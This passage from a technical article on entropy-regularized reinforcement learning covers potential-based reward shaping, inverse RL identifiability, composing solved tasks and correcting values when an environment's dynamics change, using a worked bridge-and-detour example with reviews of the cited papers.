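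Now apply this to the corrective task for a change of reward, which has reward r̃ − r and the old policy π* as its prior. Moving the prior back to π0 adds (1/β) log(π*/π0) to the reward, and that term equals Q* − V*. Since Q* is r + γE[V*(s′)], the old reward cancels:

(r̃ − r) + (Q* − V*) = r̃ + γE[V*(s′)] − V*(s).

The result is the new reward, shaped with the old V* as its potential. For the safe bridge with a toll of 2 and β = 1, the result is as follows.

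| State and action | New reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, bridge | −2 | −2 + 9 − 8.65 = −1.65 |
| A, detour | 0 | 0 + 8.1 − 8.65 = −0.55 |
| B, go on | 0 | 0 + 9 − 9 = 0 |
| G, leave | +10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| D, leave | −10 | −10 + 0 + 10 = 0 |

The exponentials of −1.65 and −0.55 are in the ratio 25 to 75, which is the correct policy for the toll. The shaped rewards after A are all zero, so value iteration starting from a table of zeros finishes in one sweep instead of three.

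To replace V* with an arbitrary bounded Φ, Adamczyk and colleagues imagine a solved task with the reward Φ(s) − γΦ(s′). Every action at s is worth Φ(s) in that task, so its best policy is the prior policy π0. Treating this as the old task gives a corrective task with reward r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and prior policy π0. A corrective task always has the same best policy as the new task, so the shaped reward has the same best policy as r.

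In the ordinary reinforcement learning setting of Ng and colleagues, multiplying every reward by a positive constant also leaves the best policy the same. With a prior policy and a fixed β, it can change the best policy. Doubling the rewards makes the penalty for departing from the prior policy smaller relative to the rewards, and the agent's use of the safe bridge rises from 71% to 86%.

### What a single environment can establish

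Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward may change the best policy "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". The converse matters to a designer who needs a guarantee for any dynamics. In a single known environment, many other changes leave the best policy the same. For example, a toll of 0.5 on the safe bridge lowers its value to 8.5, and an agent that maximizes reward alone still prefers it to the detour, which is worth 8.1. No potential produces that toll, and it can change the best policy in another environment. If the bridge failed 3% of the time, it would be worth 8.46 without the toll and 7.96 with it, so the toll would make the agent switch to the detour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result to the full set of reward transformations that preserve optimal policies.

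A soft-optimal policy reveals more, because its probabilities depend on how much better one action is than another. At β = 1, the toll of 0.5 lowers the bridge's share from 71% to 60%, and an observer can see the difference. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what such an observer can learn. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward from behavior. In the notation used here, a reward is consistent with a policy π in a given environment if and only if it has the form

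r(s, a) = (1/β) log( π(a|s) / π0(a|s) ) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

for some function v, which is then the optimal value function. Any v will do. Two rewards with the same optimal policy therefore differ only by the terms in v, and those terms are a potential-based shaping reward. The converse now holds within a single environment.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions in each, the reward has nk entries. The policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because those at each state sum to one, so n unknowns remain, one per state. The bridge example has six rewards, including the end state's, and the agent has only one real choice, so five unknowns remain.

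Adamczyk and colleagues use this result to state the converse for rewards that may depend on the next state, where it holds only on average over next states. On the risky bridge, a designer could add 1 to the reward when the bridge holds and subtract 4 when it fails. The average change is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so the best policy stays the same, even though no potential produces those two changes. That average depends on the dynamics, so a change in dynamics can make it nonzero.

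### Whether shaping speeds up learning

The shaping theorem guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same, but not that the agent finds it sooner. Adamczyk and colleagues tested whether shaping speeds up convergence in small mazes with a goal in one of the two bottom corners. They solved the task for one corner, then used its V* as the potential for the other, with β = 3 and γ = 0.99. Over 10 random initial value tables, value iteration converged faster with the shaped reward than without it.

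They then varied the maze, averaging over five samples for each setting. Shaping helped at every size up to 15 by 15 and saved more sweeps in larger mazes. They also changed the height of the wall between the start and the goals, as a stand-in for how much the two value functions overlap. Shaping sped up convergence by about the same amount at every height. Either overlap matters less than expected, or wall height is a poor measure of it.

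*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) helps interpret these experiments by comparing two Q-learning agents. One receives a shaping reward based on the potential Φ, while the other receives none but starts with every table entry for state s higher by Φ(s). Given the same experiences, the two agents make identical updates, so their tables always differ by Φ(s). Most ways of choosing actions depend only on the differences between the values at a state, so the agents also behave identically under those methods. Wiewiora concluded that an agent with a table should start from the potential instead of using a shaping reward.

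The same argument covers the soft maximum and value iteration. The shaped runs in the mazes therefore match unshaped runs that start from the random table plus the old V*. Shaped runs that start from zero also match the learning of K* after the first sweep, because starting at either V* or Q* gives the next state the value V*(s′). The maze results show that an old solution is a better starting point than a random table, even when the goal has moved to the opposite corner, but not that shaping has any advantage over a warm start.

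*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) objects that the equivalence requires both agents to see the same sequence of samples, which is unrealistically strict. For tables, this requirement is less restrictive than it looks, because two agents that choose actions with the same probabilities will also collect the same experiences on average. The equivalence is less useful for a neural network, because the designer cannot write Φ into each entry. Wiewiora left open whether shaping has its own benefits with neural networks.

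If shaping works like a starting table of values, it can fail in the same ways. Wiewiora points out that an agent whose initial values are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach a goal even once. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a subtler problem in a 25-by-25 grid with the ideal potential Φ = V*, which makes the best action's shaped value zero and every other action's negative. In ordinary reinforcement learning on the safe bridge, the bridge has a shaped value of 0 and the detour has −0.9. An agent whose table starts at zero learns nothing from crossing the bridge, because the bridge's entry stays at zero, the same as the untried detour's. If the table starts at −0.5, the first crossing raises the bridge's entry above the detour's.

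### Using the agent's own estimate as the potential

V* is a natural potential, but an agent with no related task to draw on doesn't have it. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) instead set the potential at every training step to η max Q(s, a), where Q is the agent's current estimate, η is a constant and the maximum is over actions. This potential changes as the agent learns, so neither the 1999 theorem nor Wiewiora's equivalence applies directly. They prove that the values still converge and the best policy stays the same, provided η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The learned Q is lower than the true Q by η/(1 + η) times the true value of the state, which is the same for every action.

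They tested the method on 40 Atari games by adding it to DQN, a standard deep Q-learning algorithm. For each game they tried six positive values of η with five random seeds and kept the best. Scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games, more than doubled in five, and fell in six. The median score, as a percentage of human performance, rose from 45% to 60%.

The best η for each game was chosen from the same runs used to score the method, which biases the results in its favor. The proof also doesn't cover these runs. At γ = 0.99 it allows η up to 0.005, while the best overall setting was about 2, roughly 400 times larger. In a small grid world, learning was also fastest with η above the proven limit, at about three times its value.

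Part of the gain from self-shaping may simply come from a higher learning rate. For a basic algorithm that learns only state values, self-shaping is provably the same as multiplying the learning rate and dividing the rewards by 1 + η. At η = 2, that triples the learning rate. DQN updates are more complicated, but all the Atari runs used the same nominal learning rate, and a baseline with a tuned rate would have been a fairer comparison.

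### Taking an inferred reward to new dynamics

People often infer a reward to predict or improve behavior somewhere else. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model of their old behavior cannot predict the new. A reward is supposed to remain valid after such a change. But behavior under dynamics p determines the reward only up to an adjustment by a potential averaged over p, and that adjustment may no longer cancel out under different dynamics q.

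Suppose an observer sees an agent take the safe bridge 71% of the time. The simplest reward that exactly reproduces this behavior sets v to zero everywhere, which gives 0.35 for the bridge, −0.55 for the detour and 0 for everything else. An agent trained on this reward in the risky environment still takes the bridge 71% of the time, because the goal and the ditch are both worth 0. Under the true reward, the risky bridge is worth 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 9 = 5.4, and the best policy takes it 6% of the time.

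The error comes from the difference γE_p[Φ(s′)] − γE_q[Φ(s′)], where Φ is the potential by which the inferred reward differs from the true one. A shaping reward computed from Φ at the state the agent actually reaches leaves the best policy the same under any dynamics. The observer instead fixed the average of Φ(s′) in advance, as if the bridge always led to the goal.

A second environment can help. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if the equation

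w(s) − γE_p[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃E_q[w̃(s′)]

holds at every state and action only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. The discount factors γ and γ̃ may differ. If the environments meet this condition, the two optimal policies together determine the reward up to a constant. Adamczyk and colleagues derive the condition from shaping: the reward stays ambiguous if some potential under p and some potential under q change it in exactly the same way.

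The safe and risky bridges don't meet the condition. For example, a potential at B alone changes the reward identically in both. But the observer can still use the second policy to find the number that matters, the difference in value between the goal and the ditch. From 71% and 6%, the observer can work out that the bridge's advantage over the detour falls from 0.9 to −2.7. This fall of 3.6 must equal 0.9 × 0.2 times the difference in value, so the difference is 20. The remaining potentials are equal at the goal and the ditch, and they cancel for any failure rate of the bridge.

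Cao and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes less reliable as the environments become more similar. An error of 0.1 in the measured advantage changes the inferred difference by about 0.6 when the failure rate is 20%, and by 11 when it is 1%.

For safe training, the larger difficulty is that the second policy has to come from someone who already acts well on the risky bridge. Cao and colleagues show that a second discount factor can sometimes replace the second environment, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the same option. It would not help here because no action in the safe environment leads to the ditch, so we can't learn how bad the ditch is from the agent's behavior there, whatever the discount factor.

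The alternative is to assume part of the reward. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) fix the average reward in each state under a chosen anchor policy, for example by assuming that giving a patient no treatment earns zero. This selects one reward from the consistent set, and the quality of the transfer depends on that choice. In the bridge example, G and D each have a single action, so the average reward in each is simply its reward, and the designer would have to supply the −10 for the ditch.

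Hao and colleagues then study how estimation errors in one environment affect results in the other. They have expert demonstrations from the first environment and records of transitions, without rewards, from the second. The obvious method estimates the reward and then uses it to solve the new task, so any Bellman residual from the first stage acts as a false reward in the second. Their method instead solves both Bellman equations together, as a minimax problem. It fits value functions for the two environments against a second set of functions, chosen to detect where those values violate the equations. The two methods give the same answer with unlimited data, but with limited data the joint method removes the leading effect of the first-stage residual. Errors in estimating the dynamics of either environment remain.

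They compared the methods in a sepsis treatment simulator with 128 states and eight actions, using 2,500 demonstration episodes and 25,000 episodes from the new environment. Regret is the value lost by following the learned policy instead of the best one.

| β in the new environment | Squared error in state values, two stages | Squared error in state values, joint | Regret, two stages | Regret, joint |
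|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83.4 | 6.7 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 5 | 72.8 | 6.3 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
| 2.5 | 22.6 | 2.9 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

The value estimates improved greatly, but regret fell by only about 1% to 4%. Much of the error in the two-stage method evidently had little effect on which treatment looked best. Accurate values would matter more if they were reused in another task.

Hao and colleagues changed the simulator's dynamics without making any new transitions possible. Their guarantees also require the demonstrations to cover the states the best policy visits in the new environment. Demonstrations on the safe bridge never include the ditch, so the guarantees would not apply there, however many the observer collected.

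## Can several solved tasks be combined to solve a new one?

When an agent has solved several tasks but not the one needed, Adamczyk and colleagues propose combining the existing solutions, including any from a safer environment. In their setup, the tasks differ only in their rewards, and the new reward is a known function f of the old ones. For example, f can be the minimum to represent "and", since the new reward is then high only where every old reward is high, or the maximum to represent "or". The obvious guess at the new Q function is f applied to the old Q functions.

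Suppose the agent has solved two tasks on the safe bridge with β = 1, one with a toll of 4 on the bridge and the other with a toll of 4 on the detour. At A, the guess is correct for the average, the minimum and the maximum, because the agent has no choices left after A. Errors appear one step earlier, at an added state S whose only action leads to A and earns nothing. That action is worth 6.7 in the first task and 7.5 in the second.

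| Rule f | New task | Guess at S | True value at S | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Toll of 2 on both routes | 7.1 | 6.0 | −1.1 |
| Minimum ("and") | Toll of 4 on both routes | 6.7 | 4.2 | −2.5 |
| Maximum ("or") | No tolls | 7.5 | 7.8 | +0.3 |

The average of the old values is too high because the agent mostly avoids the toll in each old task, using a different route each time, but in the new task both routes have a toll. The maximum is too low because each old task had only one good route, while the new one has two.

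### When the guess is exact

Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, found a class of problems in 2009 where solutions combine without error. The reason is easiest to see with no discounting (γ = 1) and actions that always lead to the same next state. Taking the exponential of the soft value then gives

exp(βV*(s)) = Σ π0(a|s) exp(βr(s, a)) exp(βV*(s′)),

which is linear in exp(βV*). Suppose the tasks have the same rewards until the episode ends, and the exponential of the new final reward is a weighted sum of the exponentials of the old ones. The same weighted sum then holds at every earlier state. This makes f a soft maximum, so the new task is a soft version of "or".

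The new policy is a mixture of the old ones. The weight on each old policy is proportional to a constant times exp(βV) for its task, so it grows as the agent gets closer to that task's goal. Todorov tried this on a simulated human arm with about 20 million discrete states, mixing the controllers for two targets. The hand went to one target or the other depending on where it started, and it could switch targets if pushed on the way.

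Discounting breaks the linearity, because the last factor becomes exp(βγV*(s′)). Random transitions are a subtler problem. Todorov's framework allows them, but it assumes that the controller sets the probabilities of the next states directly and incurs a penalty for departing from what would happen without control. On the risky bridge, such an agent could accept a penalty to make the bridge less likely to fail, which is impossible for an agent that can only choose between the bridge and the detour.

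For ordinary reinforcement learning, Geraud Nangue Tasse, Steven James and Benjamin Rosman gave exact rules for combining solved tasks with "and", "or" and "not" in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their tasks differ only in which goal states give high reward. An ordinary Q function is not enough because it stores the value of the best reachable goal but not which goal that is. If one task rewards the left and middle goals and another rewards the middle and right ones, taking the smaller of their Q values for "and" may give the value of a goal that only one task rewards.

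The extended Q function has a separate entry for each goal, computed as if ending at any other goal carried a large penalty. For each goal, "or" takes the larger of the two tasks' entries and "and" takes the smaller. "Not" adds the entries from two special tasks, one where every goal gives a high reward and one where none does, and subtracts the entry for the task being negated. The agent then pursues the goal with the highest entry.

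Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, showed that the agent needs to learn only the two special tasks. When each goal's reward can only be high or low, a goal's entry in any task's extended Q function is the same as its entry for one of the two special tasks. The original method learned six extended Q functions to cover the 65,536 possible tasks with 16 goals, but two are enough. To combine tasks, the agent works out which goals have the high reward in the new task and copies each goal's entry from the corresponding special task.

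These rules need deterministic dynamics. For example, one action might carry no penalty and lead to either of two goals with equal probability, while two other actions each carry a small penalty and reach one goal for certain. The first action is best when both goals give high reward and poor when only one does, but its entry for either goal includes the penalty for ending at the other. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that in some stochastic environments every non-empty set of goals has a different best action, so the number of policies to account for can grow exponentially with the number of goals.

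They also tested how much this matters in a grid of 16 rooms, where the agent sometimes slipped and moved in a direction it had not chosen. They varied the slip probability from 0 to 0.5, retraining the value functions at each setting and then combining them. In this grid, the combined policies stayed close to optimal when slips were rare and fell further behind as slips became common.

### Averaging policies that disagree

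Averages are useful when a robot has to satisfy several requirements at once. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, studied the average of two soft Q functions as a guess for the average of two rewards. They proved that this guess is never too low, and that the disagreement between the two old policies limits how far it can be too high. Their measure of disagreement is the Rényi divergence of order ½,

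D = −2 log Σ √( π₁(a|s) π₂(a|s) ),

which is zero when the policies agree and infinite when they have no action in common. At A, the policy for the first toll task takes the bridge 4% of the time and the other takes it 99% of the time, so D is 2.47. Half of that, discounted by one step, is 1.1, which is the error of the average in the table above.

Haarnoja and colleagues point out that the divergence between two different deterministic policies is infinite, and they infer that such policies are poorly suited to being combined. That conclusion looks too strong, because the error in units of reward is the divergence divided by β, and this ratio stays finite as the policies become deterministic. In the bridge example, the error rises only from 1.1 to 1.4.

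Their own simulation also supports this. A robot arm learned to push a cylinder to a given horizontal position or a given vertical one, and the researchers combined pairs of these skills to push it to a given point, without collecting new experience. With soft Q-learning, the combined policies missed three targets by 0.11, 0.09 and 0.15 on average, compared with 0.11, 0.12 and 0.18 for policies trained directly on those targets. The combined policies from DDPG, which learns deterministic policies, missed by 0.19, 0.12 and 0.09, which is not clearly worse.

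The researchers then trained a real robot arm to stack Lego blocks and, separately, to avoid an obstacle. They ran each policy 10 times with the obstacle in place. The avoidance policy never stacked the blocks. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time but still stacked the blocks in 30% of trials. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks every time. This case favors averaging because the arm could reach the block by a path that suited both policies.

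### Correcting for the disagreement

Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, turned the bound into an equation. If the new reward is br₁ + (1 − b)r₂, with b between 0 and 1, then the new soft Q function is bQ₁ + (1 − b)Q₂ − C, where

C(s, a) = −(γ/β) E[ log Σ π₁(a′|s′)^b π₂(a′|s′)^(1−b) exp(−βC(s′, a′)) ].

Without the last exponential, the right side is the disagreement at the next state, measured as (1 − b)/β times the Rényi divergence of order b, then discounted and averaged over next states. The exponential adds disagreement at later steps and gives less weight to actions that lead to a lot of it, because the agent can steer toward states where the old policies agree. The bound from Haarnoja and colleagues instead assumes an opponent who steers toward disagreement, so it can be much larger than the actual error.

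The equation for C contains no rewards, so the agent can learn the correction from records of transitions and the two old policies. The main difficulty is that C depends on b, so Hunt and colleagues trained a network that takes b as an input. They warn that the correction becomes much harder to estimate with more than two tasks. They also tried a simpler version that learns C only at b = ½ and multiplies it by 4b(1 − b) for other weights. This scaling is exact if both policies are Gaussian with equal variance and C does not depend on the action. Real policies rarely satisfy either condition, but the simpler version did almost as well as the full method on most of their tasks.

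Theorem 10 of the 2022 paper extends the correction to any bounded f. It uses the identity for correcting a guess, with f(Q₁, Q₂, …) as the guess. Write V_f for the soft value of that guess. The corrective reward is its Bellman residual in the new task:

κ(s, a) = f(r₁, r₂, …) + γ E[V_f(s′)] − f(Q₁, Q₂, …).

For an average, the old Bellman equations cancel the rewards. This leaves the negative of the disagreement at the next state, and K* equals −C. For a minimum or maximum, the rewards generally do not cancel, so the agent needs to know them. In the bridge example, κ is zero everywhere except at S, where it equals the correction in the table.

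Because the identity works for any guess, the theorem gives no reason to prefer f(Q₁, Q₂, …) over another.

### The maze experiments

Adamczyk and colleagues tested Theorem 10 in the spiral maze, with β = 2 and γ = 0.98. One solved task rewarded the agent for reaching the left wall and the other for reaching the bottom wall. They combined the two using the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". In both cases, K converged faster than a Q function learned directly, but only because the direct learner did not start from the combined guess. For "or", that guess was close to the solution before any correction.

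The plots measure convergence by the largest change in any table entry between successive sweeps. At γ = 0.98, the remaining error can be up to 49 times the latest change, so a table that is barely changing may still be some way from the solution.

### Bounds that need no further learning

An agent that has no time to learn the correction can still benefit from knowing its sign. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, worked out conditions on f that settle this. For a single old task, the guess f(Q) is never too high if

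- f(x + y) ≤ f(x) + f(y),
- f(γx) ≤ γf(x),
- f is convex, and
- f applied to the maximum over actions is at most the maximum of f.

The Bellman equation adds a reward, discounts, averages over next states and maximizes over actions, and each condition corresponds to one of these operations. Convexity is needed for the averaging step, so it is unnecessary when the dynamics are deterministic. With a prior policy, the soft maximum replaces the maximum in the last condition. If all the inequalities are reversed and f is concave, the guess is never too low. Similar conditions apply when several old tasks are combined.

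| New reward | Combined guess |
|---|---|
| Larger of the old rewards ("or") | Never too high |
| Smaller of the old rewards ("and") | Never too low |
| Negative of the old reward ("not") | Never too high |
| Weighted average of the old rewards | Never too low |

These results hold with and without a prior policy, and for random dynamics. In ordinary reinforcement learning, multiplying the reward by a positive constant k multiplies the optimal value function Q by exactly k. With a penalty for leaving the prior policy, 2Q can be too low when the rewards double. For example, doubling the rewards on the safe bridge raises the value of A from 8.65 to 17.46, which is more than double. The paper's summary table gives the opposite inequality, which is correct for an entropy bonus, but the paper defines its objective with a penalty.

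The paper also bounds the error in the other direction. For example, when the guess is never too high, the true value is at most f(Q) + C, where C here is the optimal value function of an ordinary task whose reward is the residual of the guess. This bound is less practical because finding C means solving another decision problem, and with the same effort the agent could learn K* and have the exact answer. Dividing the largest residual by 1 − γ is a shortcut, but at γ = 0.98 this multiplies the residual by 50.

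The experiments used only the lower bound. A deep Q-network learned an "or" task in a small deterministic grid, and the researchers used the two old Q functions to set a lower bound on its estimates. They tried raising any training target that fell below the bound, adding a penalty to the training loss for violations, and applying the bound only when the agent chose its actions. Over 50 runs, using the bound improved learning, and the loss penalty eliminated violations fastest.

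Applying the floor only when choosing actions also earned high rewards, even though the network's own values stayed wrong long afterwards. The floor alone was enough to act well because either old policy already solves this "or" task. An "and" task, where both old policies may be inadequate, would have been a harder test. Adamczyk and colleagues also mention that starting from the combined guess sped up convergence. They left a detailed study of this for later, and the maze experiments lack this baseline.

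### Evaluating the old policies instead

The combined guess uses the value of each old policy on its own task. The agent could instead estimate how well each old policy would do on the new task. Successor features, which André Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, make that quick to calculate when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r = φ · w. For each old policy, the agent learns the expected discounted total of each feature after each action. The policy's Q function on any such task is the dot product of these totals with that task's weights.

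In the bridge example, suppose the three features count bridge crossings, detours and departures from the goal. Taking the bridge from A gives totals of (1, 0, 0.9), and taking the detour gives (0, 1, 0.81). With a toll of 2 on both routes, the weights are (−2, −2, 10), so the value is 7 for the bridge and 6.1 for the detour. These values are correct, and changing the toll again would change only the weights.

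Generalized policy improvement (GPI) uses these values to choose an action. In each state, the agent compares the values of all actions under all the old policies and takes the action with the highest value. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) restates the guarantee that the resulting policy does at least as well on the new task as every old policy. Hunt and colleagues proved the same guarantee for soft policies.

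GPI errs in the opposite direction from averaging. It can undervalue an action because it assumes the agent will follow one of the old policies afterward. Suppose the bridge example had a third route, toll-free and worth 7.5, that neither old policy used. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent at A would find this route by comparing the actions there. But one step earlier, at S, an agent using GPI would still value going to A at 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 instead of 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75. If S offered another option worth 6.5, the agent would wrongly take it.

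Hunt and colleagues built tasks to expose both kinds of error. In an 8-by-8 grid they averaged the rewards of three pairs of tasks.

| Pair of old tasks | Averaged Q functions | GPI | Divergence correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and up, which the agent can do together | Good | Often misses one of the two rewards | Optimal |
| Left and right, which conflict | Fails to commit to a side | Good | Optimal |
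| Separate rewards in one corner, shared reward in another | Poor | Poor | Optimal |

In the last pair, the old tasks each had a reward of 1, at different spots in one corner, and both had a reward of 0.75 in the opposite corner. Averaging gives the first corner a value of 1 per step, as if the agent could collect both rewards there at once. It can collect only one, which is worth 0.5 after averaging, so the shared reward of 0.75 is better. GPI doesn't find the shared reward because neither old policy goes there.

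Hunt and colleagues repeated this last design with four simulated bodies, training most of them five times. With a point mass and a jointed arm, the divergence correction led the agent to the shared reward, while averaging and GPI mostly did not. With a jumping ball and a four-legged "ant", GPI also usually found the shared reward, but averaging again failed. A network trained directly to predict Q for every value of b did well on the point mass and the arm but did not learn a good policy for the ant. The comparison somewhat favors the correction because the researchers chose tasks that were hard for the earlier methods. On a pair of conflicting ant tasks, where GPI should do well, the correction did as well as GPI.

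GPI also depends on having suitable features and policies. If the new reward is not a weighted sum of the features, the agent can use the closest weighted sum, as *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, but the guarantee then applies only to that approximate reward. The minimum or maximum of two rewards is usually not a weighted sum of the features. In *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, Ollivier (2025) studied rewards outside the features' span and found that the same features were optimal for three families of task, those with a random goal, dense random rewards, or scattered sparse rewards. His proof assumes that a strong penalty keeps the agent close to a reference policy, so the result may not hold for agents that move further from that policy.

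An agent can guarantee optimal behavior on every weighted sum of the features by storing enough policies that one is optimal for each sum, but the number required often grows exponentially with the number of features. Alegre and colleagues reduce this number with the option keyboard, an extension of GPI in which a learned meta-policy can choose different feature weights in each state. This lets the agent switch between old policies partway through a task, or pursue a feature temporarily because it leads somewhere useful. Their algorithm adds a policy only when the existing ones cannot produce the best behavior for some set of weights. They proved that the resulting policies, combined with the meta-policy, can produce optimal behavior for every weighted sum of the features and for some rewards that are not weighted sums. In their experiments, the method outperformed others based on GPI, and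 its advantage grew with the number of features. The agent still has to train the meta-policy, but choosing among old behaviors is often easier than learning to act from scratch.

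## What must be added when the dynamics change?

When the bridge becomes unreliable, the rewards stay the same but one crossing in five ends in the ditch, so the old value of 9 is too high. The identity for correcting a guess holds under any dynamics, and it gives the size of the error almost at once. If the guess is the old solution Q*, its Bellman residual in the risky environment is

κ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE_q[V*(s′)] − Q*(s, a).

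By the old Bellman equation, Q* equals r + γE_p[V*(s′)]. The rewards cancel, which leaves

κ(s, a) = γ( E_q[V*(s′)] − E_p[V*(s′)] ).

The corrective reward is therefore the discounted change in the old value of wherever the action leads. It is zero for any action whose outcomes have not changed. The correction K* solves a soft Bellman equation with this reward, the risky dynamics and the old policy as the prior:

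K*(s, a) = κ(s, a) + γE_q[ (1/β) log Σ π*(a′|s′) exp(βK*(s′, a′)) ].

This is Theorem 8 of the 2022 paper, and it is exact however much p and q differ.

At the bridge, the average old value of the next state is 10 under p and 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 under q. The corrective reward is 0.9 × (6 − 10) = −3.6 for the bridge and 0 for everything else. Nothing changes after the crossing, so K* has the same entries.

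| At state A | Bridge | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Old value Q* | 9 | 8.1 |
| Correction K* | −3.6 | 0 |
| New value Q̃* | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| Old policy | 71% | 29% |
| New policy | 6% | 94% |

The value of A falls by 1.18, from 8.65 to 7.47. An agent that kept its old policy would lose 2.56.

Adamczyk and colleagues proved this theorem but did not test it. They also left to future work the case where an agent combines tasks with different dynamics, which they thought might matter for moving from simulation to reality.

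### What the agent needs from each environment

The agent can compute κ without a model of the safe environment. The safe dynamics p enter only through the average E_p[V*(s′)], which the agent can recover from the old table because γE_p[V*(s′)] = Q*(s, a) − r(s, a). For each transition in the risky environment, the agent computes r + γV*(s′) − Q*(s, a), which is 9 − 9 = 0 when the bridge holds and −9 − 9 = −18 when it fails. The average over transitions is κ = −3.6.

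The risky dynamics are harder to do without, because they also determine how much later corrections contribute to earlier ones. Suppose a failed crossing left the agent on a ledge with a second unreliable bridge. The correction at A would then include part of the correction on the ledge, in proportion to how often the agent lands there. Records from the safe environment contain no visits to the ledge. Old records with new rewards can be enough to learn K* after a change of reward, but not after a change of dynamics.

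The theorem also assumes that the old values are correct in states the safe environment never reaches. If the agent had never learned about the ditch and its table still held 0 there, κ for the bridge would be 0.9 × 8 − 9 = −1.8. The bridge would seem to be worth 7.2, and the agent would take it 29% of the time instead of 6%. The residual at the ditch, −10, would correct this error, but the agent can learn it only by falling in or being told.

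The formula with the two averages also requires the reward to depend only on the state and action. If the agent instead received its reward on arrival, +9 at the goal and −9 in the ditch, and nothing afterwards, the bridge would still be worth 9 when safe and 5.4 when risky. But V* would be 0 at both the goal and the ditch, so the formula would give κ = 0. The full residual gives the correct κ if the reward is included in the average over q: 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 9 − 9 = −3.6.

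If the reward changes as well, the two corrective rewards add:

κ = r̃ − r + γ( E_q[V*(s′)] − E_p[V*(s′)] ).

With a toll of 2 on the risky bridge, κ is −2 − 3.6 = −5.6, the bridge is worth 3.4, and the agent takes it on fewer than 1% of trips. The losses in state value do not add in the same way. The toll alone lowers the value of A by 0.95 and the failures alone by 1.18, but together they lower it by only 1.23, because the agent then almost never uses the bridge.

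### What a value function reveals about its dynamics

*Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (Adamczyk, 2025) uses the relation γE_p[V*(s′)] = Q* − r to infer where actions lead. If each action leads to a single next state, that state's value is (Q* − r)/γ, and the agent can search its table for a match. For the safe bridge, 9/0.9 = 10 matches only the goal, and for the detour, 8.1/0.9 = 9 matches only B. An agent that knows the reward and the discount factor can therefore tell from its table that the 9 for crossing the bridge depends on the bridge being sound.

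The method works for the value function of any policy, provided that no two states share a value. If the smallest gap between state values is δ, the table's errors must be smaller than δ/(2/γ + 2), or roughly a quarter of the gap. In the bridge example, the closest values are 8.65 at A and 9 at B, so the table can be off by about 0.08. Adamczyk tested the method in an empty 5-by-5 grid with random rewards, using 20 tasks for each size of gap. With precise values, the method identified the next state for every state and action. Less precise values gave worse models, and wider gaps allowed larger errors, as the theory predicts. When several states share a value, he suggests using value functions from several tasks and keeping only the next states that fit all of them.

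The method in its present form does not work when transitions are random. The risky bridge's value of 5.4 gives 5.4/0.9 = 6, which is not the value of any state. An agent could infer that the outcome is uncertain, but it could not distinguish an 80% chance of the goal and a 20% chance of the ditch from a 60% chance of the goal and a 40% chance of the end state. It can also recover only p from a table learned in the safe environment. It could use the recovered model to notice that a crossing has ended somewhere unexpected, but only after making the crossing.

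### How large the corrective reward can be

Someone who doesn't know q exactly may still know that it is close to p. The usual measure of closeness is the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the bridge it is 0.2. Each unit of probability that moves can change the average old value by at most the gap between the best and worst states, so

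|κ(s, a)| ≤ γ × (total variation distance) × (max V* − min V*).

In the example this is 0.9 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.6, which equals the size of κ because the failures move probability from the best state to the worst.

The bound is a product, so a small change in the dynamics can still produce a large κ. Suppose the bridge failed once in 1,000 crossings but the ditch was worth −3,990. The total variation distance would be only 0.001, but κ would still be 0.9 × 0.001 × (−4,000) = −3.6. The detour would be the better route by the same margin as before, even though an agent that made 100 crossings would have a 90% chance of seeing no failure.

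This is a problem for safe training, since rare, harmful outcomes are the usual reason not to train in the real environment. To use the bound, the designer must know how bad the worst reachable state is.

### From one step to the whole future

K* adds up corrective rewards over the future, so a bound on κ also gives one on K*:

min κ / (1 − γ) ≤ K*(s, a) ≤ max κ / (1 − γ).

The lower limit holds because the agent can always follow its old policy. This is the prior policy of the corrective task, so following it incurs no penalty and the agent receives at least min κ at every step. The upper limit holds because the penalty is never negative on average, so the agent cannot do better than receiving max κ at every step.

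For the bridge, the lower limit is −3.6 / 0.1 = −36, ten times the true correction. It is this low because it is calculated as if the agent crossed the bridge and received the worst corrective reward at every step forever, when the agent actually crosses at most once per trip.

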